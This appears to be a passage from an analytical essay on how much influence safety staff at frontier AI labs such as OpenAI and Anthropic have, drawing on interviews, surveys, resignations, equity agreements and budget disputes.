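The timing is weak evidence that the staff prompted both statements. Amodei had already signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July, and he may have been working on a 3,800-word essay before Coxon resigned. The Hugging Face attack had also given executives their own reasons to worry.

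An anonymous claim is much more useful when it concerns a particular decision that someone can check. Reporters saw the emails sent before the Hugging Face attack, for example, but nobody can check in the same way whether executives are "out of touch".

### Interviews with ethics staff at technology companies

Academic researchers can interview people who have neither resigned nor contacted a journalist. The best-known studies date from 2019 to 2023, and most of their participants worked on problems such as bias and privacy, not on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

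*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) studied "ethics owners", the employees whom Silicon Valley companies had made responsible for ethics. They had to fit their work to beliefs already common around them: that talented engineers can judge for themselves what is right, that ethical problems have technical solutions, and that ethics must not cost the company too much in the market. An ethics owner who accepts all this may persuade engineers to use a checklist, but can hardly argue that the company should not make a profitable product.

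Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. Companies mostly acted after outside pressure, such as bad publicity, and their employee performance measures often left out work on responsible AI.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with about 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. The interviewees struggled to make ethics a priority in workplaces focused on product launches. Their employers used numbers to set goals, but the interviewees found ethical problems hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. People who raised concerns took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

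All three obstacles reappear at OpenAI. Robinson complained about the sprint between launches, and the testers who felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update in 2025 had no figures to counter a favourable A/B test. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team before it was a year old. These similarities suggest that some of the trouble comes from how technology companies work and would exist even if nobody were racing to build superintelligence.

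But safety staff at the leading labs have advantages that those ethics workers lacked. Their employers have published capability thresholds, the law requires some of their reports, and their chief executives warn about catastrophe. The old interviews can't show how much difference these advantages make, so researchers would need to ask similar questions inside today's labs.

In spring 2023 Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed experts from AI labs, universities and civil society for *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*. They asked about 50 practices that labs might adopt, and 51 of the 92 people they invited replied. About 98% agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, let third parties audit their models, restrict how people use them and have experts try to make them misbehave. On average, respondents from labs agreed with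 the practices more than those from universities or civil society.

The survey recorded what people thought labs should do, months before any of the labs had published a safety framework. People who cared about safety may also have been more likely to reply. Even so, the results suggest that safety staff do not usually face colleagues who reject testing in principle. Colleagues who endorse audits in a survey might still object to a particular audit if it would delay their work by two weeks.

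### What gives a safety team influence

A review requirement helps only if the launch can't go ahead without the review. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review, according to the New Yorker. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that the requirement "just was kind of completely ignored".

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns is the best example of staff helping to stop a launch. Because the company's leaders agreed with the researchers, the case shows that researchers can persuade them, but not whether researchers could have stopped a launch that the chief executive wanted.

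The Superalignment team published research in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. By contrast, OpenAI accepted the compute demands of its new monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face attack.

The difference probably lies in how the two groups got their resources. The Superalignment team had to ask for chips every quarter while competing with everybody else. Monitoring became a condition for training and testing the most capable models, so researchers who wanted to use those models also needed the monitoring to work. An embarrassing attack had also just shown what could happen without it. A budget may therefore reflect influence a team already has as much as create it.

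**An early place in the schedule.** Test results for Astra came early enough for OpenAI to tighten its controls before the release. When managers decided on the GPT-4o update, they already had favourable results from customers to weigh against the testers' unease.

Safety staff can hear about a plan early without having a say in it. In 2024 many OpenAI employees learned from a newspaper that Altman wanted to raise trillions of dollars for a chip venture. Altman told an internal meeting that he had "looped in" the safety teams. Leike messaged him, urging him not to suggest falsely that those teams had approved the venture.

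**Access to leaders.** Few safety researchers have had better access to a chief executive than Dario Amodei had to Sam Altman at OpenAI. When Microsoft was preparing to invest in 2019, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. His top demand was to keep a clause in OpenAI's charter that would require the company to stop competing with, and start helping, a rival that came closer to building artificial general intelligence safely. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei discovered that it let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with such a rival.

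According to Amodei's notes, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman does not remember this, and Amodei now runs OpenAI's main rival, so his notes are not a neutral record. But the existence of the Microsoft provision does not depend on anyone's memory of the argument. Amodei had enough access to get a promise, but no control over the contract that undid it.

Staff can sometimes achieve more through a short conversation with the right person. As board member Tasha McCauley was leaving a meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about the release in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. The employee had informed someone with authority over Altman, but too late to affect the release.

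One source of influence is a credible threat to leave. In OpenAI's early years, its executives discussed a plan to make governments compete to fund the company. Brockman hoped governments would think it dangerous to refuse to pay. Page Hedley, an adviser, was appalled that the company might sell the technology to Vladimir Putin. OpenAI dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley thought Altman was swayed more by the prospect of losing staff than by the risk of war. Brockman says he was not serious about the plan. If so, the threat to quit achieved less than it seems.

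Safety staff can influence a lab by threatening to resign, but they lose most of that influence once they leave. When Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 to found Anthropic, OpenAI lost some of its strongest internal critics. After Leike resigned, OpenAI closed his team. Fortune (2024) listed eight more people who had left by that August, including the cofounder John Schulman.

Staff who want faster development can also threaten to quit. The staff rebellion that brought Altman back to OpenAI in November 2023 also led to Sutskever and several other directors losing their board seats. The safety researchers were a small team in a large company, so most of the people leaving in a general walkout would have been those who built and sold OpenAI's products.

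An employee who threatens to leave can win a promise and then have trouble enforcing it. That seems to have happened with OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its compute, if Leike is right that the pledge helped to keep researchers at the company. In September 2026, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which tries to solve this problem by having employees act together. The coalition is too new to judge, but it aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments", and Mishkin encouraged those who stayed to ask how they could use their leverage.

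### The companies' replies and unpublished safety work

OpenAI told Robinson in reply that it was making sure its models did not become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure". It added that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. Its pauses in August and September support the second claim, but the failure that led to the September pause makes the first harder to accept.

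Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about Coxon's posts, but it had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Its later delays are consistent with that statement.

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, gave a more favourable account than the company's critics. He wrote that many OpenAI staff worked on safety, dealing with threats such as hate speech, biological weapons and self-harm. The Vanguard USA quotes him as saying that "most of the work which is done isn't published" and that OpenAI should do more to publicise it. If he is right, people who judge the company by its research papers and resignations will underestimate how much safety work it does.

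His account contradicts Leike's less than it seems to, because OpenAI could have spent heavily on filtering hate speech while neglecting the Superalignment team's work. Filtering has obvious commercial value because it protects a product already on sale, while the Superalignment team was preparing for systems that did not yet exist. When the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing," according to Tech Brew.

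French-Owen could see that many colleagues worked on safety, but he was less able to tell whether they won their arguments. A safety team can have no say in when a model launches, even if it blocks millions of harmful messages.

He also described conditions that would make careful review difficult. OpenAI had tripled its workforce to more than 3,000 within a year, so at least two thirds of its employees had joined in that time. "Everything breaks when you scale that quickly," he wrote. A small team built the coding agent Codex in seven weeks, in what he called a "mad-dash sprint". His description of the pace is more convincing because he was not a critic of the company.

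### Who speaks and who stays quiet

Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement that let it take back their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, if they disparaged the company or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Employees understood that they would also lose the shares, which could be worth a great deal of money, if they refused to sign. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and the terms became public in May 2024.

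Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that it would change its paperwork. But employees can be afraid to speak even if the company never uses such a clause, because they can't know in advance that it won't. The small number of public complaints before May 2024 is therefore weak evidence that staff were content.

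Unvested shares also affect staff. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he also criticised. Mills points out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably collected their shares before leaving. Resignations may therefore come long after the events that caused them, so it is risky to attribute one to what the lab was doing at the time.

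People who still work at a lab also have to consider their jobs before speaking publicly. OpenAI recently dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to Mint. There is no evidence that they were whistleblowers, but the dismissals are likely to make their colleagues more cautious about talking to journalists. California's frontier AI law protects safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it offers less protection to those who go to the press.

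Lab employees seemed less afraid to speak publicly in September 2026. Hubinger kept his job at Anthropic after saying publicly that there was more than a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind also voiced their worries under their own names. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, said researchers had previously kept quiet to avoid seeming too alarmist. But the people who talked to Mills about unreleased models two months later did so anonymously. Employees may find it easier to say that AI is dangerous than to describe what happened in a particular meeting.

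The number of public critics is a poor measure of how many safety staff are unhappy. Two labs with 200 safety employees each could have the same number of public critics even if five times as many people were unhappy at the second. At the first lab, 20 might be unhappy and half of those leave. At the second, 100 might be unhappy, but most are waiting for their shares and only one in ten leaves. Each lab loses ten people, and if half of them speak out, each has five public critics.

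Selection also skews public accounts the other way, toward failures. A tester whose objection leads to another week of testing has no reason to resign and probably can't tell anyone about it. Routine successes therefore rarely become public, while a failure can lead to a resignation and an essay in a national magazine.

Some former employees also have an interest in how people see their old company. Leike joined Anthropic soon after leaving OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reported that Rosie Campbell, who had been on an OpenAI team that considered the risks of advanced AI, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk owns a rival lab, and his lawyers called her as a witness. Her testimony still has an advantage over a post on X, because witnesses speak under oath and have to answer the other side's questions.

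An anonymous survey of all current and recent safety staff at several labs would avoid many of these problems. An outside organisation could ask each person how often in the past year they had recommended delaying a launch or a training run, and what happened next. If 60 people had asked for a delay and 45 had got one, readers would interpret Robinson's resignation differently than if only five had.
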